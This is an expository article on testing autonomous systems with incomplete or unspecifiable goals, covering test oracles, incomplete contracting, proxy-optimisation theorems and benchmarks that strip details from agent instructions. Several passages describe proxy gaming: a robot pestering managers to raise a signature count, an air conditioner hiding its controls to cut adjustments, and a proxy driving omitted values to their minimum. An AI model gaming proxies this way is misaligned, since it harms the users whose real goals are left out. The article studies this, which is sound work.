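# Testing autonomous systems whose goals are incomplete, uninterpretable or impossible to specify

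## What is tested when the goal is not fully given

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes a goal from someone and works out for itself how to reach it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, distinguishes such systems from merely automated ones. A robot in an assembly plant may work without help, but the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict every decision it makes. A self-driving car or household robot, by contrast, meets circumstances that nobody listed beforehand.

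Engineers test an autonomous system by putting it in a situation, watching what it does and deciding whether that was right. To decide, they need to know what the right behavior would have been, and often nobody has written it down. The user may have left out a detail or used a word that matches nothing in the system's model of the world. Some users want something, such as a comfortable room, that may be impossible to state as a rule.

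### The parts of a test

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of work that uses language models to judge software, divides a test into an input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The oracle can be a rule, another program or a person. The review's running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns false. To approve that answer, the oracle needs a source for the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the "test oracle problem", and they note that without an automated oracle a human has to make that judgement.

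An oracle can work without complete information about the system. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only a partial oracle, which can determine whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given version of the program. It acknowledges that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's and lets whoever wrote the code change decide. This convention is workable for a code change but harder to apply to a robot that takes orders from a whole office.

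A specification is a statement of what a system must achieve or avoid, precise enough to check behaviour against. An instruction is what the system is told to do. Engineers also call it a command, an assignment or a mission. For the leap-year function, the instruction is a number, and the specification covers every number. For an autonomous system, the instruction is usually a sentence, and the specification behind it may exist only in the speaker's head.

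Verification means showing that a system meets a stated specification, by proof, exhaustive search or statistical evidence. Validation means checking that the specification itself expresses what people want. Suppose a rule requires a car to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. Verification can establish that the car always does so, while validation would check whether ten feet is the right distance on an icy street. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines validation slightly differently, as comparing the finished product with its intended use, an idea it takes from the ISO 9000 quality standard. It adds that validation requires insight into the user, which verification does not.

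NIST's outline also defines testing narrowly, as the measurement of stated characteristics by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, and NIST acknowledges there that some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria. Under that definition, performance against a goal that nobody can write down can be evaluated (NIST's broader term) but not tested. In everyday usage, a test is any deliberate trial that ends in a verdict, and the methods for vague goals need this looser sense. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, invited public comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation until 6 October.

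Engineers do offline testing before they put a new or changed system to use, and online testing while it operates. Leahy and colleagues show why neither suffices alone, using the example of a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To confirm that figure in real traffic, a company would have to keep unverified cars on the road for a very long time. Engineers therefore derive narrower requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system, and they can run many simulated trials before release. Simulations include only what their builders thought to put in, so the real system also needs a monitor, a program that reports when the running system violates a stated property or assumption. A monitor can report that a car's brakes no longer slow it as fast as they should, but it cannot select a response, such as braking earlier, stopping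 altogether or keeping to less hazardous roads.

Leahy and colleagues call precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite of verification, but say these are hard to get. People expect a human decision-maker to do what is "reasonable", but what is obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to state as requirements for a machine.

### Incomplete, uninterpretable and unspecifiable goals

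A goal is incomplete when its instruction omits information needed to pick the intended outcome, though someone could supply it. In NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2001), a white paper by Elena Messina, Alex Meystel and Larry Reeker, a person tells a mobile robot to "Go to the window nearest to me" instead of giving it the coordinates of a destination. The command leaves out how close to the window the robot should stop, though the speaker could have added "half a metre". Messina and her colleagues expect the robot to work out the distance itself, from what it has done in similar cases or from the room it needs for its next movement. It could also make a clarification request, which means asking the user for the missing information.

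A goal is uninterpretable when the system cannot map it onto the objects, states and actions it can represent or observe. The window command is uninterpretable to a robot whose map has walls, free space and coordinates but no category for windows. Adding "half a metre" does not help this robot, while a robot with better vision might carry out the command at once. Whether a goal is interpretable therefore depends on the system as well as on the words. The 2001 paper says a system should register what it does not know, and gives the example of a robot that mistakes a curtain hung in a doorway for a wall or a door. A robot that suspects this mistake can process its camera data differently or use a touch sensor, if it has one.

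A goal is unspecifiable when no statement written in advance gives the right verdict on every outcome. NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, the white paper for the institute's first workshop on the subject in 2000, describes an air-conditioning system that comes close to this. The system must hold the temperature near a value Θ, to an accuracy ΔΘ, and the humidity near a value h, to an accuracy Δh, at each time t. Engineers can check both with instruments. The system must also satisfy

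F_t(Θ, ΔΘ, h, Δh, t) ≤ ΔF,

where F_t stands for the combination of conditions that people prefer. Nobody has that function. The white paper proposes that the system learn it by recording when the occupant switches the ventilator, the cooling unit or the humidifier on and off, and what the temperature and humidity were at the time. If the occupant adjusts the controls less often, the system is working better.

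The count of adjustments is a proxy for an objective that is not written down. It can mislead, because a guest who has given up on the controls touches them as rarely as a contented one. The example also may not be unspecifiable in the strict sense. The unknown function might still be definite, and for a single occupant with steady tastes, enough observation might recover it. The white paper then adds more users with different habits, and a hotel owner who wants to cut the energy bill while keeping complaints below a set level. A formula fixed before the guests arrive now has to weigh one person's comfort against another's and both against the bill, and it is much less likely to get every evening right.

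These are working definitions, and real instructions often mix the three. "Make the room comfortable for the meeting" omits the meeting time, may refer to a calendar the system cannot read, and requires comfort, which the people present will judge differently.

### How the problem reached NIST

NIST treated these questions as a measurement problem. In 2000 it began a workshop series, *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS)*, to define ways to evaluate how well intelligent systems perform. In the proceedings of the first workshop, *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems*, Meystel and Messina write that engineers and researchers were dissatisfied with control engineering's evaluation techniques when they applied them to intelligent systems. Those techniques suit a controller with a target value, where the error is the distance from the target.

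According to NIST's 2000 white paper, which Meystel drafted with contributions from many others, designers of autonomous systems do not know the conditions under which the system will work, their list of variables is incomplete, and the goals "can be formulated only in general". The paper offers autonomy as the remedy, with the system settling while it runs what the designers could not. It contrasts closed systems, for which users can fully list the specifications in measurable variables, with open ones, in which the problem is not totally clear and many variables emerge only during operation. It considers an intelligent machine excessive for closed systems.

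The scoring method in the same paper fits the closed systems better than the open ones. It collects a subsystem's required outputs into a target vector, measures the actual outputs, and determines how far they fall within the zone of acceptable performance. The justification is that the outputs of interest are always known quantitatively. This is true of temperature and humidity, but comfort, the paper's own example, has no agreed number to enter in the vector.

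NIST's 2001 paper contains a similar tension. Its opening section states that the job and the expected performance "must therefore be defined at the outset". One page later, it expects the job definition for an intelligent system to be less specific than for an ordinary one, and calls for the system to interpret incomplete commands. Both demands can be met if the tester has a fuller description of the goal than the system does. A tester can write down which window counts and where the robot should stop, give the robot only the vague command, and compare what it does with the full description. This works for incomplete goals because the tester has the missing information. It can also work for uninterpretable goals, as long as the tester understands the goal that the system cannot. It does not work for goals that are impossible to specify, because the tester cannot write the full description.

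The 2001 paper goes on to list 18 abilities that tests should measure. Several concern sensors and maps. Those that bear most directly on unclear goals are the abilities

- to interpret "high level, abstract, and vague commands" and convert them into plans the system can act on
- to re-plan during execution and adapt to changes in the situation
- to handle wide variation in surroundings and objects
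- to work with incomplete and imperfect knowledge
- to evaluate its own performance and improve.

According to the paper, most of the 18 items on the list can be evaluated numerically. The list sets no task or pass mark for any of them, so it is better read as a plan for tests than as a test.

The call for the third meeting, NIST's *2002 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'02) Workshop*, listed "Understanding Incomplete and Ambiguous Assignments" among its topics and included the question of who determines the criteria for success. Judging by the table of contents of the 2002 volume, NIST's *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems*, the topic did not get its own session. The volume groups its papers under headings such as mobility, planning, hazardous domains and uncertainty of representation. Individual papers did touch on the topic. In the first, Rong Gao and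 Lefteri Tsoukalas of Purdue University argue that experts who code instructions in advance can hardly provide for every scenario, and that engineers tend to call a machine intelligent if it handles the exceptions properly.

### The robot that collects signatures

One example from NIST's 2001 paper involves nearly every difficulty. Someone tells a mobile robot to get the necessary signatures for a document, which can't be signed electronically. The robot has to work out which signatures are necessary; for a purchase, the level of management that must sign depends on the amount. It then has to find these people, ask them to sign, and physically present the document. If a manager is not in the office, the robot can search elsewhere or arrange another time. If the manager is away, it must choose between waiting and going to someone with equivalent authority.

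Messina and her colleagues compare this machine with a non-intelligent robot that receives exact names and locations and has to consult its supervisor when somebody is missing. They treat consulting the supervisor as a sign of a less intelligent machine, which is debatable because an unauthorised signature on a large purchase may do far more harm than a short interruption.

The errand combines the three kinds of goal. It is incomplete because the word "necessary" leaves out the names, which a purchasing rule would supply. "Equivalent authority" is uninterpretable to a robot whose staff directory lists names and rooms but not who can sign. No office is likely to have settled, for every case, how insistently a robot may pursue a busy manager. The following table shows how each gap affects a different part of a test of this errand.

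| Part of the test | Gap that disturbs it most | What happens on the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Incomplete goal | The robot lacks the list of signatories; the tester needs that list to score the robot's choice. |
| Situation | Uninterpretable goal | A deputy is standing in for the manager, and the robot's model has no such role. |
| Plan | Incomplete or uninterpretable goal that comes to light late | The robot set out on an assumption about who would sign, and the assumption fails halfway. |
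| Learned behaviour | Unspecifiable goal replaced by a proxy | The robot learns from the number of signatures per day and begins to pester people. |
| Verdict | Unspecifiable goal | Every signature is in place, but two observers disagree on whether the robot behaved acceptably. |

Judging whether a system has passed a test can be hard even when observers agree on the goal, because there can be several correct ways to achieve it. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, gives this as one reason the oracle problem is particularly difficult for robots. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the same problem in software agents built on language models. Correctness there is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can lead to different but equally acceptable answers on different runs, and an answer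 acceptable to a product manager may not be acceptable to a technical lead.

A tester can still choose more informative cases. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tests that distinguish plausible but incompatible readings of a requirement. Suppose the document is for a cheap purchase that any manager may approve. A robot that applies the purchasing rule and one that simply goes to the nearest manager will both return with a valid signature. An expensive purchase would distinguish the two robots if the nearest manager lacked the authority to sign for it.

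Even then, a wrong signature does not show where the error arose. The robot may have misread the instruction, failed to recognise the right person, or kept to a plan that was no longer valid. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* reports that, across robotics, the root cause of a failure is often unclear when engineers detect it only at the level of the whole system. To find the cause, a tester has to change one part of the errand at a time, starting with the wording of the instruction, and keep the rest the same.

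## Why many objectives cannot be written down in full

The office that sends a robot to collect signatures could give it a longer instruction that includes the purchasing limits, a list of deputies and a rule about how often to knock on a manager's door. Enough additions of this kind would complete some objectives, but others could not be completed beforehand with any amount of work. If an objective is only laborious to specify, the tester can specify it fully for the few cases in the test. If it is impossible to specify, somebody has to judge the outcomes afterwards.

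There are four common explanations for why people leave objectives incomplete: there are too many contingencies to list, people use knowledge they cannot state, they form some preferences only when they see the outcome, and words such as "careful" mean different things in different contexts. Some of these explanations show only that a full specification would take a lot of work.

### Too many contingencies to list

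Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's instructions with the contract between a principal who wants something done and the agent who does it. Real contracts fall short of the ideal "complete contingent contract", an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. For example, a deal to buy 100 pounds of peas for $200 next Tuesday looks complete, but it omits exceptions the parties intend. They do not mean to require delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

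Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists give for gaps in contracts. The people drafting a contract fail to think of some circumstances and decide that others are not worth the effort of covering. They also leave out terms that would be expensive to enforce or that depend on facts a court could not verify. Designers of reward functions, the rules that score a machine's behaviour in training, face similar limits. They leave out rewards that no known technique can get a machine to learn, much as drafters leave out terms a court could not verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call complete contracts "routinely impossible", but several of the gaps they describe result from decisions to save money or effort.

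*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to large language models. A complete contract would have to define the best action and the reward for every pair of input and output. The paper considers this practically infeasible because real applications are too complex for anyone to generate all the possibilities. The obstacle is still the amount of work required, though here that amount is enormous.

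A railway example in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. A controller sets two switches as two trains approach a junction, so there are four possible settings. People rate them 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and nobody would rate them one at a time. A single wrong rating can also cause disaster. If the controller's ratings match people's on the three safe settings but give the crash 1.0, it will choose the crash.

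However, people rarely need to rate every setting. "Never let two trains meet" rules out every collision between trains in one line, just as the leap-year rule covers every year. A large number of cases makes an objective hard to specify only when no short rule covers them. The more serious problem is that a sensible rule may give the wrong answer in a case nobody thought of. But once someone mentions a hurricane, for example, a lawyer can add a clause about it in a few minutes. So this argument shows that full specifications take a lot of work and that the people writing them cannot be sure when they have finished, but it does not identify any case that could not be written down.

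### Knowledge people use but cannot state

In the air-conditioning example from NIST's 2000 white paper, the system has to satisfy a comfort function that nobody knows. The white paper compares this with welding, where the quality of a seam depends on many factors, some of them hard to measure, and the function that relates them is typically unknown. A welder may recognise a good seam at a glance without being able to give the formula.

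B. Chandrasekaran, a contributor to the white paper, gives the example that people's eyes and brains treat parts of a scene that move at similar speeds as one object, but people cannot normally use that knowledge when they reason deliberately about something else. According to a footnote in the same paper, people may instead group the parts first because they are close together, and only then conclude that they move at the same speed. The disagreement supports the general point, because if people could find such rules by introspection, there would be little to argue about. But Chandrasekaran stated the proposed rule in a sentence, and an experiment could check it, so other people may still be able to measure knowledge that its owner cannot state.

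NIST's proposal that the air conditioner learn from a record of its occupants' adjustments depends on this possibility. The system might also relate their choices to the weather outside. Each adjustment is evidence that the room had become uncomfortable enough for someone to act, while an evening without adjustments is weaker evidence that the room was comfortable. So the record shows roughly where comfort ends but little about which of two tolerable settings is better. If someone turns on the cooling in a hot, damp room, the system needs data on other combinations of heat and damp to tell which was the problem.

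More data would help with these difficulties, but behaviour reflects people's beliefs as well as their wishes. A guest who turns the cooling to its maximum may want a very cold room, or may wrongly believe that this will bring it to a moderate temperature faster. Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from behaviour alone. An engineer therefore has to add assumptions about the mistakes people make or use other evidence, such as asking the guest. Unstated knowledge makes a specification hard to obtain, and sometimes impossible to obtain by observation alone, but a correct one may still exist.

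### Preferences that form on seeing the outcome

A guest who has always lived in a dry climate may have no opinion about humid sea air until the first night in the hotel. A trial stay could reveal a taste the guest already had but had never noticed. But if the stay created the taste, no earlier statement could have included it. Of the four explanations, this one gives the clearest reason to call a specification impossible.

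The contract literature only indirectly supports the idea that some preferences do not exist before the outcome does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe "planned renegotiation", in which the parties could write a complete contract but choose not to because they expect better information later. They see a similar choice for designers, who can develop a fuller reward now or wait until they have learned more. But information can arrive late without any change in what people want. A farmer who will not know the size of the harvest until August already prefers a higher price in May. Planned renegotiation therefore explains why waiting can be wise, but does not show whether the preference existed before the outcome did.

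Specifying a procedure partly solves the problem of late preferences. The hotel can tell the system to hold the room at 22 degrees for an hour and then ask the guest. Anyone can check afterwards whether the system asked and whether it followed the answer, but no one can judge whether the room suits the guest until the guest says so. Contracts can similarly leave a question to an outside adjudicator, who will know more when it has to be decided.

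### Words whose meaning depends on context

Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, suggest that the people ordering a system and the people building it should agree on measurable values for ordinary words. "Hot" might mean 35 degrees Celsius or more. That threshold could work for the air in a factory but would be useless for an oven or a cup of tea.

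"Careful" is harder to define. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot has learned to move boxes across an empty room. After training, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot ignores the vase because it earns rewards only for moving boxes. Carefulness seems to require going around the vase, but it may not if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients and nobody minds about a broken vase. Alternatively, the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that knocking it over will anger the gods and make their recovery less likely. The right action changes between these cases, even though the room and the robot's movements are the same.

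Adding a clause for each situation would turn context into another long list of contingencies, which would also take effort to write. The list cannot settle cases in which people know all the facts and still disagree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield believe that in many settings there is no easy answer to whether breaking the vase is acceptable. They also draw on work by the economists Arrow and Sen to argue that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on people's assessments of their own utility. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that judgement will conflict with some people's values.

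In a hotel lounge with several guests, an engineer can write a rule for weighing one guest's comfort against another's, but there may be no rule whose results all of them would accept. L. Fogel, another contributor to NIST's white paper, makes the related argument that any measure of performance has to be made from some social entity's point of view, because the same task may be worth a lot to one person and little to another. If the hotel owner has the authority to decide whose comfort counts, the engineer can specify the owner's objective, even if no specification would be right for everybody.

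### What courts and customs add to a contract

Incomplete contracts still work well enough that people sign them every day. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a human mover who is paid for each box under a contract that doesn't mention vases. The mover would still walk around a vase in the way. In their view, the written text is only part of the contract, and society supplies the rest as implied terms.

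Courts interpret ambiguous contract terms, fill gaps and award damages. Employers fire clumsy movers, and other customers hear about the damage. The mover may also feel guilty or incompetent. Both sides know about these pressures when they sign, so the customer can forget to mention vases without great risk. The mover is protected too, because the deal will include reasonable obligations, such as avoiding breakage, but not unreasonable ones, such as finishing the job after the customer has locked the door.

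A robot has no wages to lose and is not troubled by a bad reputation, and it may be unable to predict what the people around it would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose giving robots the ability to predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful, and to count that judgement against the action when choosing what to do. They consider programming a particular community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need such outside norms.

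An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a human agent has personal interests, which the contract must align with the principal's, whereas a machine gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, because the machine can then achieve a high reward in ways that leave people worse off.

The paper also discusses 1991 work on contract theory by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who considered a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Such a teacher will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, a designer who can measure how fast a self-driving car arrives, but not how considerately it treats other drivers, may do better to reward speed less.

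### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this concern mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first published in 2020. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. The value of a state s to that person is U(s), a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

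The robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and increases with each of those J. It keeps changing the world until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the omission and justify it by citing engineering and cognitive limits. They do not try to prove that a complete list of attributes is impossible.

The first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

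For example, suppose a robot has a budget of 10 to divide between two goods, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. The value to the user is √x + √y, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The best choice is an even split, worth √5 + √5, or about 4.47. A robot whose proxy is x alone will spend the whole budget on x and reach √10, or about 3.16, which is 29% less. The table shows such a robot starting with 2 units of each good, assuming it uses up the unspent budget before it takes anything from y.

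| x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | Value to the user, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The user gains while the robot spends idle money and loses once it starts taking from y. The proxy rises the whole time, so anyone who watches only the proxy will miss the turning point. This robot leaves the user slightly better off than at the start, but it would only have harmed the user if it had begun from the even split.

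Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that, for any level of value u, however small, maximising any such incomplete proxy will eventually bring value down to u or lower if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee fails without a condition called compactness. The condition holds if, for every u, the set of states that are worth at least u and that the resource limit allows, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

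The proviso about floors limits what the theorem can show about real cases. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither good below zero. The feasible set is compact. A robot that starts with 2 of each good, worth 4, ends with about 4.25 of x and none of y, a small improvement. It stops there because y has reached its floor. If it starts with 3 of each, worth 6, optimizing the same proxy lowers the value to about 4.25.

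Neth also objects that compactness excludes every value function with a lower limit, even though proxies can cause losses under those functions too. One such function is the square-root example, which illustrates the first theorem but is not covered by the second because its value can never fall below zero.

A specification that includes every attribute can still fail, because it also has to state how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. In the budget example, the proxy 2x + y includes both goods, but its maximum is still 10 units of x and none of y, for a value of 3.16. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, some proxy with the right attributes and the wrong trade-offs will push value down to a level η or below if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less. The frontier consists of the states in which no attribute can increase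 unless another decreases. Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One such proxy would have it give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues state explicitly that their proof shows these proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

Neth would call the air conditioner's count of adjustments, which fits neither pattern exactly, a correlated proxy. People do not value such a quantity in itself but use it because they believe it correlates with something they do value. A system could reduce the count by making the room more comfortable or by making the controls harder to reach.

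### How far a partial specification can go

Many engineers respond to vague goals by giving them a structure. In *Ontological Perspectives for Autonomy Performance*, Huang, Messina and colleagues (2008) assume that someone must assign an unmanned system a goal before anyone can measure its performance. They started to build an ontology, an organised vocabulary of concepts and their relations, as a template for stating mission goals. It describes a goal in terms of the mission, the environment and the operator's interaction with the system, and it draws on requirements for urban search-and-rescue robots, among other projects. They presented these as early results.

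A template like this can remind people to fill in details such as the terrain or how often the operator will be available, but it gives them no way to check whether those details are correct.

Grimm and colleagues specify a task by filling in a template with the nouns, verbs and modifiers that matter, the relationships between them, the assumptions, and some complete scenarios. They apply it to a robot that guards a factory. The robot patrols, approaches anyone it detects, asks for a security pass and raises an alarm if there is no valid one. Writing out these rules reveals that the robot will keep detecting and confronting the same person. Grimm and colleagues add the verb "track" to fix this, and note that two people in the building would require a further addition. Each gap was easy to close once they had found it, which suggests that much of this robot's goal could be specified with enough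 effort.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, describes the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system as a significant bottleneck for verification and suggests that researchers develop and agree on some. It also warns that any argument for a system's safety is useful only in the context it was made for, so a completed template would need revision when the robot moved to another factory.

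The user may also not need to specify everything. In the budget example, requiring the robot to keep at least 1 unit of y raises the final value from 3.16 to 4.00, and a minimum of 2 units raises it to 4.24. The user does not have to say how much y is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy correctly measures the value of the others under that restriction, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the user. They acknowledge that making a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. A ban on side effects would also be wrong when the trauma patients are waiting and the vase is in the way.

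In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy, the person revises the proxy at regular intervals. Each revision can guarantee some improvement if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. Their pessimistic theorem therefore applies to a fixed proxy that a robot pursues without restriction, and an incomplete goal can still be useful under supervision.

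A robot controlled by a language model might avoid the vase without any clause about it, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who know that movers should not break vases. This would supply some of the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found missing in 2018, and it weakens the argument from contingencies more than the others. Common knowledge includes what most people find comfortable, but perhaps not what a particular guest finds comfortable. It cannot include a preference that the guest has not formed yet, and where communities disagree about the vase, the model's answer will suit only some of them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* still treats incomplete contracts as unavoidable for such systems.

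A model's guess also differs from a court's ruling because the user has not agreed to be bound by it and may never notice that the model guessed. To measure how often such guesses match what users meant, testers can remove a known detail from an instruction and observe what the system does without it.

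## Removing information from an instruction and measuring the effect

This method compares how one system handles two versions of the same task. Suppose the office robot's full instruction names the three people who must sign a purchase order, and the tester can check that it comes back with all three signatures. The tester deletes one name, sends the robot out again and applies the same check. If the robot usually succeeds with the full instruction and usually fails with the shorter one, the missing name is the likely cause, because nothing else has changed.

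Researchers mostly apply the method to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools such as a browser or a file system. Agents are convenient to test because a tester can reset a simulated office in seconds, and because existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks) supply complete instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 reports of software faults. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a procedure for removing information from many kinds of task and released 285 reduced instructions. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported 20,160 runs by 20 combinations of model and agent software.

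### Making the shorter instruction

The tester starts with tasks the system can already do, because removing information can do little to lower the score of a system that fails even with the full instruction. Pu and colleagues took tasks from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work in a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, in which the agent repairs real programs; and MCP-Atlas, in which the agent has to choose among many online tools. For the last two, they kept only tasks that several reference models had solved at least once in three attempts. Full success was so rare in TheAgentCompany that they instead kept the 13 tasks on which models passed at least half of the intermediate checks on average.

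Next, the tester decides what to remove. In LHAW, a language model splits the instruction into short pieces of information and sorts them into four kinds:

- goal: what to produce
- constraint: the limits and methods to follow
- input: where to find the data
- context: background knowledge, such as which team "the team" refers to.

The model also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how much damage a wrong value would do, and guessability measures how easily the agent could work out the right one. The priority for removal is

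priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of an output file may have a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing the folder has a guessability of 0.5, which lowers its priority to 0.5.

The tester can then delete the information or blur it. One LHAW task asks the agent to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue and gives the exact colour code. Deletion leaves an instruction to change the header's colour. Blurring replaces the colour with either a vague reference ("a specific shade of blue") or a generic phrase ("an appropriate color"). Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on 233 candidate office instructions altered in these ways. The model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the instructions with deletions, 27.5% of those with generic phrases and 19.2% of those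 with vague references. The researchers suggest that a vague reference encourages a confident wrong assumption, whereas an obvious gap may be easier to notice. The released instructions were all made by deleting one or two pieces of information.

Huang and colleagues had the model GPT-5.6 Sol draft six reduced versions of the instruction for each of 48 computer tasks, then reviewed the drafts. Each version leaves the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full instruction asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the one with a missing goal gives the file's location but not what to do with it. The drafting guidelines also call for checking the names, descriptions and error messages of the agent's tools, since these could reveal the information removed from the instruction.

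The 2025 study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed much more information. It used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that human reviewers had judged sufficiently specified. The researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise each issue so abstractly that an agent could not solve it from the summary alone. The median summary kept only 3% of the named items in the original.

### Confirming that the deletion matters

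Some deletions make no difference, because the agent can find the information elsewhere or because everyone would guess the same value. Pu and colleagues therefore run agents on each reduced instruction several times and classify it as "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed and the results vary, or "benign" if every run succeeds. They discard an instruction if the deletion has turned it into a different but complete task. For example, deleting the ages from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users. Of the 233 office instructions with deletions, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks.

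Three failed runs are weak evidence that success is impossible. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three times in a row. The outcome-critical label also depends on the agent. Without asking any questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the 31 SWE-Bench Pro instructions that Pu and colleagues had labelled outcome-critical, while GPT-5.2 solved none.

The filter for new tasks can also miss cases. If the spreadsheet instruction no longer gives a colour, an agent that makes the header green has followed the instruction fully but still fails the original check. That failure is meaningful only if a real user who left out the colour would have objected to green.

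Huang and colleagues did not use trial runs to filter their instructions, but the changes still lowered success on 45 to 48 of the 48 tasks, depending on the version.

### Loss and recovery

The tester then runs the same system on both versions and scores both against the original intent. A third set of runs uses the reduced instruction but lets the system ask questions. Let F be the score with the full instruction, R the score with the reduced one, and Q the score with the reduced instruction and questions. Then

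loss = F − R

recovery = (Q − R) / (F − R).

For example, a system might complete 60% of tasks with full instructions, 35% with reduced instructions, and 50% with reduced instructions when it can ask questions. Removing the information lowers the completion rate by 25 percentage points. Allowing questions restores 15 of those points, so the recovery is 15/25, or 0.6.

Published figures often use ratios other than recovery. In the same example, the system reaches 83% of its full score when it can ask questions (50/60), and its score is 43% higher than without questions (15/35). Vijayvargiya and colleagues report both ratios. A system that gained nothing from its questions would have a recovery of zero but still reach 58% of its full score (35/60).

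Recovery is undefined when the loss is zero and unreliable when the loss is small. It can also exceed 1. On SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 88% with full instructions, 69% with reduced ones and 91% with reduced ones when it could ask questions, for a recovery of 22/19, or about 1.16. The model probably did not work better from a partial instruction and a conversation than from the complete text. The 100 reduced instructions came from 75 tasks, so some tasks counted more than once in the reduced score. This may explain part of the excess over 1, and chance may explain the rest.

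A small loss can also mean that the system was weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4 Pro running in the agent software OpenClaw had the smallest average loss of the 20 combinations in AM-Bench, 17.8 points, but it succeeded in only 35.4% of runs with full instructions and 17.6% with reduced ones. GPT-5.6 Sol in the same software lost 60.4 points but still outperformed DeepSeek V4 Pro with reduced instructions, succeeding in 24.3% of runs. Testers should therefore report the scores along with the loss.

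### How much agents regain by asking

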